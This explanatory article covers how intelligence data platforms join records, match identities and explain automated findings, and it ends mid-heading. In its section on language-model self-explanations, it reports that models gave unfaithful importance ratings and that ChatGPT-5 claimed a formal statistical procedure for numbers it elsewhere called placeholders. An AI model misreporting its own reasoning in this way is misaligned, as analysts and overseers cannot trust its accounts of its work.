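# Explainability of automated pattern detection in intelligence analysis

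## What intelligence analysts do and what data platforms do for them

Intelligence analysts turn collected material into judgements for people who can act on them, such as ministers, police chiefs or army officers deciding where to send a patrol. An analyst's assessment answers the person's question, gives the grounds for the answer and states how sure the analyst is. Since the early 2000s, intelligence agencies and armed forces have moved much of this work onto data-integration platforms, software that joins data from many separate systems so that people can search and analyse them together. The platforms also produce automated findings, which are any results the software presents to an analyst, such as a match between two records, a link, an alert, a ranking or a drafted summary. These findings often come without a reason that the analyst can check. Explainability is the degree to which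 a person can find out why the software produced a finding and what real events or circumstances led to it.

### From sources to an assessment

Scholars and agencies disagree about what intelligence analysis is. Blanchard and Taddeo (2023), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence for Intelligence Analysis*, quote four competing definitions and then adopt an account from US military doctrine, in which analysts refine data into information and information into intelligence. Data are raw material, such as the recording of a phone call. Information is the meaningful part of the data, extracted and verified, such as a transcript with the speakers named. Intelligence combines several pieces of information to support a decision. The work runs in a cycle. A decision-maker sets priorities, the agency collects data, its staff translate and label the data, analysts weigh and combine the results, and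 the agency sends out a report. The reader's reaction then changes the priorities for the next round.

Analysts work with intercepted communications, satellite and drone images, reports from human informants, and public data such as news and social media. A data platform adds administrative files to these. Journal du Net's *Au coeur de la guerre en Iran*, a French account of how the American company Palantir's products work, mentions extracts from criminal records and surveillance video alongside wiretaps and informants' reports. Each kind of source can mislead in its own way. The speaker in a genuine intercept may be lying, and a satellite image of a building doesn't show who is inside.

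*Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), a guide from Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, calls a question a puzzle if analysts can answer it by collecting information. Where the enemy will attack is a puzzle, and tanks and radio transmissions are its pieces. The guide calls a country's foreign policy in ten years a mystery, because nobody can look up the answer or knows how many pieces there are. Software does better with puzzles. Blanchard and Taddeo describe a neural network that searched satellite images of some 35,000 square miles of south-eastern China for surface-to-air missile sites. It matched the 90% accuracy of human analysts and worked eighty times faster. But most of the commentators they review doubt that software can predict particular events such as a terrorist attack.

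Agencies bought the software mainly because of the volume of data. Dstl observes that the problem for most of history was too little information, but now there is too much, and it arrives in many forms and at many speeds and is hard to verify. Blanchard and Taddeo quote a director of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, who estimated that examining twenty years of future imagery by hand would take eight million analysts. The volume of text has grown too. According to American defence officials cited in UA.News' *US Marine Corps opens Maven to all units*, one military platform, the Maven Smart System, takes in about six million pages a day. Reading them all would require 12,000 people, each reading 500 pages a day.

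These numbers are a good reason to sort data by machine, but they don't show that the output is knowledge, and Dstl is sceptical that it is. In its example of crime data, an officer who gives a verbal warning may prevent a crime and leave no record, so the data partly describe what police officers chose to write down. Someone who receives the data after a long cleaning process may not know this. Analysts therefore care about provenance, the record of where and when a piece of data originated and what people or programs have done to it since.

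### How the software developed

Before computers, analysts drew link charts by hand, writing names in boxes or circles and connecting them with lines that represented a phone call, a shared address or a payment. Police forces used such charts widely against organised crime from the 1970s. In the 1990s the British company i2 put them on screen with its program Analyst's Notebook, which could lay out a large network and rearrange it in seconds. For the most part, analysts still decided which records went into the chart.

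In 2004, the 9/11 Commission, the official US inquiry into the attacks of September 2001, found that agencies had held separate pieces of information about the hijackers and had failed to put them together. Congress responded the same year with a law that required agencies to share terrorism information across their databases. Government demand grew for software that could search many systems at once.

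Palantir, which Peter Thiel and others founded in 2003, built its business on this. The Week's *Why Palantir is fast becoming one of the world’s most notorious companies* traces the original idea to fraud detection at PayPal, the payments company Thiel co-founded, and reports early funding from In-Q-Tel, a venture capital firm that funds projects for the CIA. Palantir's two core products are Gotham, for military, intelligence and police users, and Foundry, mainly for civilian ones. Both connect to a customer's existing databases and present the contents in one interface, work that a former employee described as "really extravagant plumbing with data".

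The US Defense Department launched Project Maven in 2017, at first to have software pick out objects in drone video. The project led to the Maven Smart System, for which Palantir is the main software contractor. The system now combines sensor and intelligence feeds so that users can identify targets and weigh responses on one screen. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, says it replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (ExecutiveGov, *Cameron Stanley*, 2026). A five-year contract in 2024 opened it to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations by region or function (Albon, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*, 2024).

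Language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to answer questions and write prose, came last. Palantir launched its Artificial Intelligence Platform, which connects such models to a customer's own data, in April 2023. Journal du Net reports that Palantir demonstrated the platform with military uses from the start, and that US forces have since used Claude, a model made by Anthropic, in operations in Venezuela and Iran.

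An analyst who drew a line on a paper chart could explain why it was there. On a modern platform, a program can add a line automatically when it matches two records, so the analyst may not know the reason for it.

### Who uses which platform

*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Maven's users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 in September, during the American war with Iran. Stanley told the same conference that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. Both figures come from officials who champion the system, and neither measures how often its findings were right.

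NATO and Ukraine use Maven too, and in November 2026 Poland bought it for about $300 million over five years, according to UNN's *Poland has signed an agreement with Palantir on using AI for defense* (2026). Calea Europeană's *Ar fi stupid să nu-l folosim* (2026) reports that defence authorities in Denmark, Finland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden also run some form of Palantir software. The Dutch army wants a European alternative by 2028, and Poland is developing two systems of its own that might eventually replace parts of Maven.

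Among Palantir's rivals, the French company ChapsVision has had the most visible success with intelligence services, with its platform ArgonOS. France's domestic intelligence service, the DGSI, turned to Palantir in 2016 under the threat of jihadist attacks. Boursorama's *Renseignement et IA* reports that the DGSI later said no other product on the market had met its needs. In June 2026 the French prime minister announced that ChapsVision would replace Palantir. The American tools will stay in place until the new ones are ready, and Palantir considers its contract fully in force, according to NDTV's *France Drops US Spy Software Palantir, Bets On Homegrown AI* (2026). Germany's domestic service, the BfV, had picked ArgonOS a month earlier, though it can't use the software widely until German law changes (Antena 3's *Agenția germană de spionaj a refuzat gigantul american Palantir*). The French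 government justified its choice by the danger of depending on a foreign supplier. How well each platform explains its findings doesn't seem to have been a factor, at least in public.

### One finding from record to action

An invented case shows the steps a finding goes through on any of these platforms. A port office types a tanker's name, flag and arrival date into its own database. This is the source record, and a typing error here can carry through every later step. The platform brings the record into its ontology, a shared model of typed objects, such as ships, people and phones, and the links between them. Matching software then treats this tanker and one with a slightly different name in an insurer's files as the same vessel, a step called entity resolution. A scoring program compares the tanker's movements with those of similar ships and raises an alert because the tanker's position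 signal stopped for eleven hours close to a port under sanctions. The analyst sees a score of 87 out of 100 and a line explaining that the length of the gap and the distance from the port counted most. She opens the port record, looks for a satellite image from those hours, and checks whether other ships lost their signal in the same waters that night. If she still suspects the tanker, she reports that it probably took on sanctioned oil, and a commander who has never seen the alert decides whether to board it.

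The commander depends on every step but sees only the last one. If the matching software merged two different tankers, the movements that looked odd may belong to neither of them, and the commander can't tell this from the score.

### Two kinds of explanation

When the analyst asks why the tanker is on her screen, she may mean why the software flagged it or what the ship is actually doing. Suppose a bank's software blocks a card, and the customer calls to ask why. The bank replies that the payment was six times the usual amount and came from a country where the card had never been used. This is a model explanation, an account of why the software produced a given output. It may be entirely correct and still leave open whether a thief has the card or the customer is on holiday.

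"I flew to Lisbon on Tuesday" is a substantive explanation, an account of the real-world event that produced the pattern the software found. Somebody had to talk to the customer to get it, because more detail about the bank's program would not have revealed it. The trip also doesn't explain why the program gave no weight to the airline ticket on the same card a week before, which is a question about the model. Either account can be wrong when the other is right. The bank may misreport what triggered the block while the customer tells the truth about Lisbon, or it may describe its program accurately to a thief who is lying.

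CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, makes a similar distinction in a report on how people and AI systems explain things to each other. It describes three levels at which features of a situation can be relevant. A "cluster" is a set of features that typically occur together, a "belief" gives a reason why they do, and a "policy" justifies the belief and connects it to action. In the bank example, the large payment and the new country form the cluster, theft is the belief, and blocking the card is the policy. The software went from the cluster to the action without anyone having established the belief. A bank can tolerate this because a phone call undoes the harm. An agency that detains or bombs people because of a cluster has no such remedy, so in intelligence work someone has to establish the belief before the agency acts.

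### Who needs an explanation, and for what

The analyst needs both kinds of explanation. A model explanation helps her decide which records to open and whether the alert is worth an hour of her time. She then has to find most of the substantive explanation herself. Dstl believes that analysts trust a system less when they can't see how it got its answer, and that this slows everything down. It also concedes that analysts spend some of the time AI saves working out why the system answered as it did. Dstl bases both points on talking to analysts and watching them work. It also tried controlled experiments but found them less helpful than it had hoped, partly because in intelligence nobody may ever learn the right answer.

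The weights inside a scoring program are mostly of no use to a decision-maker. A commander wants to know what the tanker was doing, how sure the analyst is, and what innocent explanation would fit the same facts. CREST advises people to fit an explanation to the listener's knowledge and goals. That advice applies to the analyst, who receives one kind of explanation from the software and has to give the commander another.

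Overseers (inspectors, judges, parliamentary committees) usually review the work months later. They ask whether the agency was allowed to hold the data, which version of the software ran, who approved the report and what that person had seen. To answer these questions they need the data's provenance and a log of what each program and person did; a persuasive account of the tanker helps little. Nobody can reconstruct these records afterwards if the platform didn't keep them.

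Someone affected by a finding, such as a traveller whom an airline turns away or a man whose flat the police search, can do little with a general description of the algorithm and needs to know which record triggered the finding. They may be able to explain that a debt belongs to a brother, or that the person in the file has the same name but a different date of birth. Agencies often withhold the record because it could expose an informant or a method of interception, so the person who could have corrected the error immediately never learns of it.

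## How separate databases are joined into one model

A port office, a phone company and an officer who runs informants keep records in different forms and for different purposes. Before an analyst can search them together, engineers have to connect the platform to each source, decide what its contents represent, set rules on who may see them, and arrange for updates and corrections. Most of the public detail on this work comes from Palantir's own documentation, which describes what the software can do but seldom how a given agency has set it up. The documentation for Foundry is current. Much of the detail on Gotham comes from the *Back-End Application Overview*, a help page with a 2013 copyright, though Palantir's *Introduction* to the current programming interface still describes an object database with a "dynamic ontology". The same steps occur in i2 Analyze, a platform from the company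 behind Analyst's Notebook.

### Copying the data or leaving them in place

Once engineers have an address and a login for a source, they can either copy its data into the platform on a schedule or leave the data in place and send each query to the source. For the second option, Foundry uses a virtual table, which is a pointer to a table in an outside system. According to Palantir's *Virtual tables*, the agency then avoids outdated copies and doesn't pay to store the data twice. However, searches may run more slowly, and virtual tables lack the version history Foundry keeps for its own datasets.

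The version history matters when an inspector asks a year later what the port register contained on the day the analyst looked at it. If the agency copied the register and kept the old versions, the platform can produce that day's table. If the agency only linked to the register, the answer depends on what the port office kept.

An agency sometimes cannot copy an outside database into its own store. i2 Group's *i2 Connect gateway* gives the example of a data provider whose terms forbid the customer to store a copy, so analysts can reach the data only through a connector. But users with the right permissions can upload what they retrieve to the platform's shared store, according to i2 Group's *Connecting to external data sources*. If the source later corrects a record, the correction may not reach the uploaded copy.

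### From columns to objects

The platform next fits the data into its ontology, the shared model of objects and links. Palantir's *Core concepts* explains the mapping by comparison with a spreadsheet. A table of ships becomes an object type called "ship", each row becomes one ship, and each column becomes a property such as name or flag. If two tables share a value, such as a phone number, engineers can use it to link a ship to a phone.

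Free text takes more work to add to the model. Gotham typically imports reports as documents, and a separate extraction program can turn the people and places in them into objects. A crude extraction program may link a man to a ship even when the report says he was never aboard, because the sentence mentions both.

Each organisation has its own ontology. In Palantir's examples, a police force would have objects for suspects and arrests, and a military unit for combatants and enemy camps. heise online's *Missing link*, a German account of the technology, lists link types such as "knows", "was with", "witness" and "suspect", and concludes that the ontology determines what is visible, what is linked and what counts as relevant. If the designers provided no link weaker than "knows", an analyst with a photograph of two strangers at a bus stop has to overstate their connection or leave it out.

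A wrong mapping also does more damage than a typing error, because it affects every row. Suppose the port office writes the day first and an engineer tells the software that the month comes first. An arrival on 25 April produces an error that somebody will notice, since there is no twenty-fifth month. But every arrival on 3 April becomes 4 March without producing an error.

### Three records and what becomes of them

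The tanker from the earlier invented case is named Orla Star. The port register gives its arrival as 03/04/2026 and lists a contact number ending in 0932. A phone company's file shows a five-minute call to that number from a phone ending in 4417 on the evening of 3 April. In a report of 9 April, an officer wrote that an informant's cousin saw a man named Anton with phone 4417 around the end of March.

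The platform uses these records to create linked entries for a ship, a phone and a person. The records are easy to join here because the phone numbers are exact; names and addresses are much harder to match. The analyst's screen shows Anton joined to phone 4417 by a line marked "uses", and the phone joined to the Orla Star by a line marked "called". This reads as if Anton phoned the tanker on the night it arrived, but none of the three records shows that he did.

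| What the analyst sees | What the record holds | What someone assumed or left out |
|---|---|---|
| Orla Star arrived on 3 April | A clerk typed 03/04/2026 two days later | The day comes first, and the clerk copied it correctly |
| Phone 4417 called Orla Star | Phone 4417 called the contact number on the port form | The number reaches the ship and not an agent who handles forty ships |
| Anton uses phone 4417 | An informant repeated what his cousin saw once | One sighting became a habit, and Anton still had the phone on 3 April |

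The picture may still be right, since each assumption is reasonable. But the analyst won't know that anyone made these assumptions without opening the records behind the lines.

### Why two analysts can see different networks

Governments label documents with a level of secrecy and often with the countries that may receive them. Palantir's *Classification-based Access Controls* explains that Foundry can enforce these labels. A user cleared for Top Secret can also open Secret data, and a user from Britain or Canada can open a file marked for release to both. A dataset built from several others is at least as restricted as the strictest of them. If the informant's report is secret and the port register is open, a table built from both is secret, and a coastguard officer can't open it even to read the port's rows. These controls are off by default, and Palantir has to help configure them.

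Finer rules apply to single objects and properties. According to Palantir's *Object and property security policies*, an object that a user isn't allowed to see doesn't appear, and a property that the user isn't allowed to see appears as an empty value. An analyst without access to the object for Anton sees a tanker that received a call from an unknown phone, with no sign that anyone knows more, while a colleague with access sees a man connected to the tanker. An empty field is similarly ambiguous, because it could also mean that nobody recorded the value.

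Designers can reduce this problem. The older Gotham software has a "discovery" permission, which lets users learn that data exist without reading them, so they know to ask. Palantir (2026) has added an option in Foundry to show security markings beside properties, though whoever builds the screen must turn it on. Agencies won't always want either feature, since the existence of a file on Anton may itself be secret.

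An analyst's edit can change what her colleagues are able to see. Palantir's *Configure restricted-view-backed object types* gives the example of a ticket that is visible only to its assigned team. If someone assigns the ticket to another team, the first team can lose access to it.

These finer rules also apply only when data is read. Palantir's *Access control propagation* warns that they don't carry over to an exported file, an edit to another object or the text that a language model is working with. The person who ran the query was allowed to read the result, but someone who later receives the file or the model's summary may not be. Classification labels and other mandatory markings carry over to datasets built from the marked ones, so Palantir advises customers to use them for any data that needs protection downstream.

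### Keeping the copy current and correcting it

Once the platform has copied a database, the copy can fall out of date. Palantir's *Core concepts* for data connections describes scheduled copying, either in full or in increments. Incremental copying works well for a phone company's call log, which only grows. It works less well for a port register, because clerks correct old rows and a program that looks only for new rows can miss the corrections.

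Updates can also stop. If someone raises the classification of a source above the limit of the project that uses it, Foundry shows a warning and won't rebuild the affected data until someone resolves the conflict. Anyone still cleared to read the existing copy may be looking at old data. A ship's flag copied in January looks the same on screen as one copied this morning, unless the designer put the date next to it.

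Analysts' corrections complicate matters further. Palantir's *How user edits are applied* sets out two rules for a conflict between a user's edit and the source:

- By default, the user's edit always wins. If an analyst changes Orla Star's flag from Panama to Liberia in April and the owner registers the ship in Gabon in June, the platform will still show Liberia in July.
- Under the alternative rule, the more recent value wins. The software compares the time of the edit with a single timestamp for the whole source row. If the analyst corrects the arrival date on 10 April and a clerk adds a berth number on 12 April, the row gets a newer timestamp and the wrong arrival date returns.

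Neither rule depends on which value is true. Each suits a different kind of data, so whoever configures the platform has to know which kind a source holds. Users can't directly undo a single edit; they have to make another one. An object that a user created by hand stays in the platform even after the matching row disappears from the source.

How far a correction spreads depends on the system. In Gotham, each investigation has its own view of the data, where analysts can test competing hypotheses without affecting anyone else's work. A correction doesn't appear in other investigations until the analyst publishes it. In Foundry, the correction goes into datasets that the platform manages. It reaches the port office's own register only if engineers have also built a routine to send changes back. *Connecting AI to Decisions with the Palantir Ontology*, by Palantir's chief architect, Krishnaswamy,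 describes such routines. Without one, the error stays in the register, and the next agency to copy the register will copy the error too.

### Provenance and audit logs

To check the line between Anton and the phone, the analyst needs to know its provenance. Besides the database name, this includes who made the observation, what programs and people did to the data afterwards, and who changed which value and when. She also needs both the date of the observation and the date of entry. The cousin saw Anton at the end of March, but the officer typed the report on 9 April. If the platform sorts events by date of entry, Anton seems to have had the phone after the call, although the only sighting came before it.

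Commercial systems differ in how much they record about the sources and history of their data. In the Gotham design, a data source record links each property to its source, so an object can show a phone number from one database and an email address from another. A separate database stores the history of changes to each object. In i2 Analyze, users can see the separate pieces of source data behind a merged record, according to i2 Group's *The merge contributors view*. But i2 Group's *Source references* lists only five things that a reference from an outside source can contain (type, name, description, location and image), and only the name is compulsory. None of these is a date, so the date of observation has to go into the description or a property of the record itself. In knowledge graphs from the American mapping-software company Esri, provenance is off by default, according to Esri's *Add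 provenance to a knowledge graph*. Customers who turn it on can also record how much confidence they have in a source.

An audit log records who did what on the platform, when and where, as Palantir's *Audit logs* explains. In the invented case, it would show that the analyst opened Anton's file at 10:14 and exported it at 10:20, but not that the word "uses" came from a cousin's single sighting. An investigator needs the log to trace a leak and the provenance to find the cause of a false link. The two overlap when someone edits the data, since an edit is both a user's action and part of the value's history.

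A detailed audit log can therefore create false confidence in the findings. It can also be incomplete. When an organisation exports its Foundry logs, the export covers only actions attributed to that organisation, and Palantir notes that actions by automated accounts typically have no such attribution. An overseer working from the export could therefore miss a change made by a program. It can also be hard to establish what an analyst could see at the time. For one of Foundry's access filters, Palantir's *Manage restricted views* says that the platform keeps past versions of the rule but can't keep a complete history of each user's attributes and group memberships.

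### Missing sources and repeated ones

A search covers only the sources that someone has connected, so when the analyst looks for Anton and finds nothing else, an unconnected database may still hold records on him. On her screen, a missing source looks the same as a clean record. She may not know which sources are connected, because administrators can make the list of data feeds visible only to certain teams, according to Palantir's *Connecting to data*. An agency may leave a source out because the law forbids joining it, because the owner refuses, or because nobody got round to it.

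Repeated sources make a claim look better supported than it is. Suppose the police copy the officer's report about Anton into their own database, a border agency uses the police entry for a watch list, and a foreign service summarises the watch list in a message that comes back to the first agency. The platform now has several records about Anton from separate organisations, all of which go back to one cousin. Intelligence services call this circular reporting.

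Counting copies of a report as independent evidence can distort a judgement. Suppose the analyst starts out believing there is a 10% chance that Anton arranges illegal oil transfers, which is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that a given report is three times as likely if he does as if he doesn't. One report multiplies the odds by 3, which makes them 1 to 3, or a 25% chance. Three independent reports would multiply them by 27, which makes them 3 to 1, or 75%. If the second and third reports are copies of the first, the chance should stay at 25%.

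Software for merging records doesn't by itself detect that two records are copies of the same report. According to i2 Group's *Identifiers in i2 Analyze records*, i2 Analyze gives each incoming piece of data an origin identifier for where it came from and a correlation identifier for the real person or thing it concerns. i2 Group's *Merge* states that pieces of data can merge when their correlation identifiers match and their origin identifiers differ. The police copy and the border agency's copy of one report would meet both conditions, as would two independent reports. To catch the repetition, someone has to keep the original report's number with every copy, but agencies often remove that number before sharing to protect the informant.

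### Arguments for and against joining the data

Arguing on Palantir's behalf, Krishnaswamy says that separate databases hide connections and that an ontology joins the databases in terms that the people doing the work already use. The same access rules then apply to people and to AI programs, and the system records when someone made a decision, which version of the data they had and which application they used. A paper file or a spreadsheet attached to an email offers none of this. His example is a fictional medical equipment maker that loses a supplier and traces the affected orders in a few clicks, so it illustrates the idea but does not test it. Hesse's police force, which has used Gotham since 2017, offers some practical support. Heise online cites an officer responsible for running the system there, who calls every use in daily work a huge success.

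In Techdirt's *How Palantir Is Mapping Everyone’s Data For The Government*, Nicole Bennett, who studies government data at Indiana University, accepts that investigators can now do in hours what used to take weeks. But she objects that mistakes and biases spread just as fast and reach many more people. Palantir's Gotham software breaks files into small components and reconnects them. She fears that patterns in the data will be enough to put someone under suspicion, which once required specific evidence about an event. Neither the public nor elected officials can see how the software weighs those patterns. She also expects agencies to find new uses for the joined data, often far from its original purpose.

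heise online adds a practical worry about dependence on the supplier. A customer can export certain data from Palantir's system, but the structures that give the data their meaning work only inside it. An agency that changes supplier, as France's DGSI is about to do, could keep its records and lose part of the account of how they became objects and links.

Neither side offers a count of the connections that integration has found or the errors it has spread. Much of the disagreement is about whether corrections reach as many users as mistakes do. A joined system could in principle spread corrections better than separate ones, because one correction could reach every user at once. In practice, an analyst may correct the link between Anton and the phone in her own investigation and never publish the change, while the file that a colleague exported last week still shows the old link.

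## How records are matched to the same person, place or object

Few records share anything as exact as Anton's phone number. Suppose a later report gives his full name as Anton Chaykin and his birth year as 1979, and the analyst wants to know whether he appears in a border agency's file of ten million travellers. The file holds many Chaykins, some under other spellings, and a clerk may have mistyped the birth year of the right one. Entity resolution must determine which of these records, if any, is his, and every later program will treat the matched records as describing one man.

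### From raw fields to one entity

The software first puts the fields into a common form. It ignores capitalization, writes all dates in the same order and adds country codes to phone numbers. This makes comparison possible, but it can also destroy evidence, such as accents that distinguish two surnames.

Comparing every record with every other becomes impractical as the number of records grows. An agency with a million records of its own and ten million traveller records faces ten trillion possible pairs. The software therefore compares only records that share a detail that is quick to check, such as the birth year or the first letters of the surname. Engineers call this blocking. Blocking can miss a true match. If no rule pairs two records, the software never scores them, and the analyst has no score to question. Using several rules reduces the risk that an error in one field hides the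 right pair.

The software then compares each remaining pair field by field. The simplest programs check only whether the values in a field match. Others allow for near matches, for example by counting the letters that must change to turn one name into the other. An empty field should not count as evidence for or against a match.

The software adds up the results of the comparisons to score each pair of records. It accepts pairs above an upper threshold as matches, rejects those below a lower one and sends the rest to a person for review. It then groups the matched pairs, so if record A matches B and B matches C, all three become one entity.

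The right match threshold depends on the harm an error would do. An agency should require a higher match score before detaining someone than before reading their file. But if a platform stores a single merged entity for both purposes, the same threshold applies to each.

### The Fellegi-Sunter model

In 1969 Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter, statisticians at Canada's national statistics office, published a theory of how to score a pair. Splink, a free matching program from the British Ministry of Justice, still uses it. The model needs two numbers for each field:

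- m is the probability that the field agrees when both records belong to the same person. It is below 1 because people change phones and clerks mistype names.
- u is the probability that the field agrees when the records belong to different people. MoJ Analytical Services, the ministry's data team, gives the example of sex, on which two strangers agree about half the time. On date of birth they agree about once in 10,000 if their ages are spread evenly over thirty years.

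A field that agrees adds log2(m/u) to the score, and a field that disagrees adds log2((1−m)/(1−u)), which is normally negative. Because the logarithm is to base 2, each point gained doubles the odds of a match and each point lost halves them. The software also needs the prior odds, which are the odds, before any comparison, that two records belong to the same person. For one man in a file of ten million travellers, they are about 1 in 10 million.

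Suppose the analyst compares what she knows about Anton with one traveller's record. The surname and birth year are the same, but the phone number is different.

| Field | Result | m | u | Odds multiplied by | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | agrees | 0.95 | 0.001 | 950 | +9.9 |
| Birth year | agrees | 0.9 | 0.015 | 60 | +5.9 |
| Phone | disagrees | 0.6 | near 0 | 0.4 | −1.3 |
| All three | | | | 22,800 | +14.5 |

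The evidence multiplies the odds of a match by 22,800, but they started so low that they are still only about 1 in 440. Counting people gives the same answer. One traveller in a thousand shares the surname and 1.5% of those share the birth year, so the file contains about 150 strangers who agree on both. Anton's own record would show this mix of agreement and disagreement about a third of the time (0.95 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.34). Dividing 0.34 by 150 gives odds of about 1 in 440.

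If the analyst later obtains a passport number and it agrees (m 0.9, u 1 in 10 million), the agreement adds another 23.1 points and raises the odds to about 20,000 to 1 in favour. This assumes that nobody forged the passport and that no clerk copied the number from a wrong record. Either would make the agreement worthless as evidence.

Leaving out the prior odds can make a weak match look certain. Health Samurai, which makes software for matching patient records, converts the points into a score between 0 and 1 without using the prior odds, and warns users in its documentation to treat the score as a ranking. With that formula, the traveller without the passport number would score above 0.9999, although the chance that he is Anton is about 0.2%.

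### Where m and u come from

Engineers can estimate u from pairs of records drawn at random. Almost all such pairs belong to different people, so the share that agrees on a field is close to u. True matches are rare, which makes m harder to estimate. If reviewers have labelled some pairs, engineers can estimate m by counting how often each field agrees in the true matches.

Without labels, engineers usually turn to expectation-maximisation. The software starts from rough guesses for m and u and uses them to calculate how likely each pair is to be a match. It then recalculates m and u, counting each pair in proportion to that likelihood, and repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing. Because many non-matching pairs agree on sex but few agree on postcode, for example, the software soon gives postcode more weight. The procedure can settle on a poor solution, such as one that matches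 members of the same household when the engineers wanted the same person.

The resulting weights reflect how people filled in the forms. MoJ Analytical Services' *Specifying and estimating a linkage model* notes that a mismatch on gender may be stronger evidence against a match than a mismatch on name, because people enter names in more varied ways. In Real World Data Science's *Deduplicating and linking large datasets using Splink* (2023), a worked example with a gender mismatch gives a 94% probability of a match, lower than for most true pairs.

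An average value of u can be badly wrong for a particular name. About one South Korean in five has the surname Kim. If Anton's surname were Kim and the file covered South Korea, u would be about 0.2, and agreement on the surname would add 2.2 points instead of 9.9. Some programs adjust u for how common each name is. Programs that don't will produce more false matches among people from communities with few surnames.

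The model also assumes that the fields are independent of one another, both among pairs of records that match and among pairs that don't. Two brothers in one flat share a surname, an address and perhaps a landline. Once the analyst knows that they live together, the shared landline is almost no further evidence that their records belong to the same person, but the model gives it full weight. Health Samurai warns that using related fields can count the same evidence more than once.

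### What the analyst can read from the score

The table above is a complete model explanation, and it is faithful because the points are the calculation itself. If the analyst learns that an informant guessed the birth year, she can subtract its 5.9 points and see the odds fall to about 1 in 26,000. She can also ask an engineer where the 0.001 for the surname came from. These checks don't prove that m and u are right, and the score doesn't show whether a smuggler was travelling on Anton's passport.

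Matchers based on machine learning take in both records whole and return a match decision or a single score instead of this table. But they can use context, such as the fact that "Bill" is short for William, without anyone writing a rule for it.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scale and Generation*, trained record-matching models 1,215 times on nine datasets of products, software, publications, books and films. They measured performance with F1, which combines precision (the share of claimed matches that are right) and recall (the share of true matches that the software finds) on a scale up to 100. Models that condense each record separately before comparing them had an average F1 of 72.5 to 81.5, depending on model size. Models that read both records together averaged 83.0 to 84.1 when they returned a score and 84.4 to 87.7 when they wrote "yes" or "no".

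They are also slow. The smallest model that scores a pair by reading both items together handled about 473 pairs a second on one graphics processor. At that rate, the ten trillion pairs in the border example would take about 670 years, so these matchers still depend on blocking.

The averages hide a tendency to rely too heavily on shared titles, which should worry an intelligence agency. In the film dataset, two records with the same title almost always described the same film in the training data. In the test data, 28.7% of the non-matching pairs shared a title, such as two entries for *From Time to Time* with the same director and different years. Larger scoring models relied more on the title. Average precision fell from 96.9% for the smallest model to 76.4% for the largest, though the models still found about 99% of the true matches. Results for the largest model varied widely between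 training runs. The problem disappeared when Zhang and colleagues balanced the data. A matcher trained on data in which few people share a name could make the same error on data in which many people do.

The book dataset produced the opposite error. Most of its true matches in the test data had combinations of fields that were absent from the training data, and the scoring models found only 43% to 51% of them. An agency could face this problem when it connects a new database with unfamiliar columns.

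Performance also dropped when Zhang and colleagues trained matchers on one dataset and tested them on another. The scoring models averaged 64.9, the yes-or-no models 73.8, and the models that condense each record separately 30.3. These figures are a better guide than the higher ones unless an agency has labelled many pairs from its own files.

### When a language model explains its own match

A general language model can match records without special training, and it will give reasons when asked. Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, tested three such models on ten datasets. All three matched restaurant listings perfectly (an F1 score of 1, on a scale from 0 to 1). On watches, the small model Llama 3.1-8B scored 0.59 and ChatGPT-5 0.96. On fictional car parts, which the models couldn't have seen before, they scored between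 0.74 and 0.80.

The explanations were less reliable than the matches. Teofili and colleagues asked each model to rate the importance of every field and to propose a change that would reverse its answer. They then deleted the fields with the highest ratings. The model's performance fell less than when they chose the fields using methods that alter the input and rerun the model, so the models' own ratings were a poorer guide to which fields had determined the answer. For changes to whole fields, the models' proposals reversed the answer in 63% to 81% of cases, compared with 82% to 100% for the methods that rerun the model.

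Rewording the request often changed the order of importance. When Teofili and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 how it had produced the ratings, it mostly claimed to have carried out a formal statistical procedure, but in several answers it described its numbers as "illustrative placeholders". With two of the three kinds of prompt, Claude 4.6 Sonnet's explanations were also much less faithful when the match was wrong, which is when an analyst most needs a good explanation.

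Rerunning the model many times for each pair takes a lot of computation. To reduce this, Teofili and colleagues used the model's own ratings to choose which fields to alter, which nearly matched the quality of the full methods with a tenth to a hundredth of the computation. Neither their study nor that of Zhang and colleagues used records of real people, so neither measured how often such a matcher would confuse two travellers.

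### False merges, false splits and chains

A false merge treats two people as one, and a false split treats one person as two. After a false merge, Anton's entry might include another man's trips, debts and phone calls, making Anton look busier and better connected than he is. After a false split, his suspicious trips might be under one entry and his payments under another, so that neither stands out enough for anyone to examine it. Raising the match threshold produces fewer false merges but more false splits.

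Grouping can create a false merge even when each comparison looks reasonable. Suppose record A is Anton Chaykin, born in 1979. Record B is "A. Chaykin", with no birth year and a phone number ending in 4417. Record C is Alexei Chaykin, born in 1954, with the same phone number as B. B resembles A in name and C in name and phone number. If the software accepts both matches, it combines all three records into one man with two birth years, even though it would have rejected a direct match between A and C.

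Long chains of links are more likely to merge records of different people. If 1% of accepted links are wrong and the errors are independent, an entity of twenty records joined by nineteen links has about a 17% chance of containing at least one wrong link. Engineers can require every pair in a group to match, or send any group with conflicting birth dates for review. Requiring every pair to match will split some real people whose old and new records have little in common. Under either rule, the platform should keep the original records and the reason for each link, so that someone can separate two people merged by mistake.

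### Names in more than one alphabet

Anton's surname in Russian is Чайкин. An English-speaking clerk may write Chaykin or Chaikin, a French one Tchaikine and a German one Tschaikin. A blocking rule based on the first letter would never compare the English spellings with the French or German ones. Rules based on sound can group these spellings together, but they also group unrelated people with similar names.

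Transliteration can also remove differences between names. Several Chinese surnames with different characters become "Li" in the Latin alphabet, so agreement on the Latin spelling is weaker evidence of a match than agreement on the original characters. It helps to keep the original script wherever the source recorded it.

Officials can make the same mistake without software. In December 2003 Macedonian border officers detained Khaled el-Masri, a German citizen, apparently because his name resembled that of Khalid al-Masri, a man linked to the September 11 hijackers. The CIA then held him in Afghanistan for about four months. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2012 that Macedonia was responsible for serious violations of his rights.

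### Mistaken identity on watch lists

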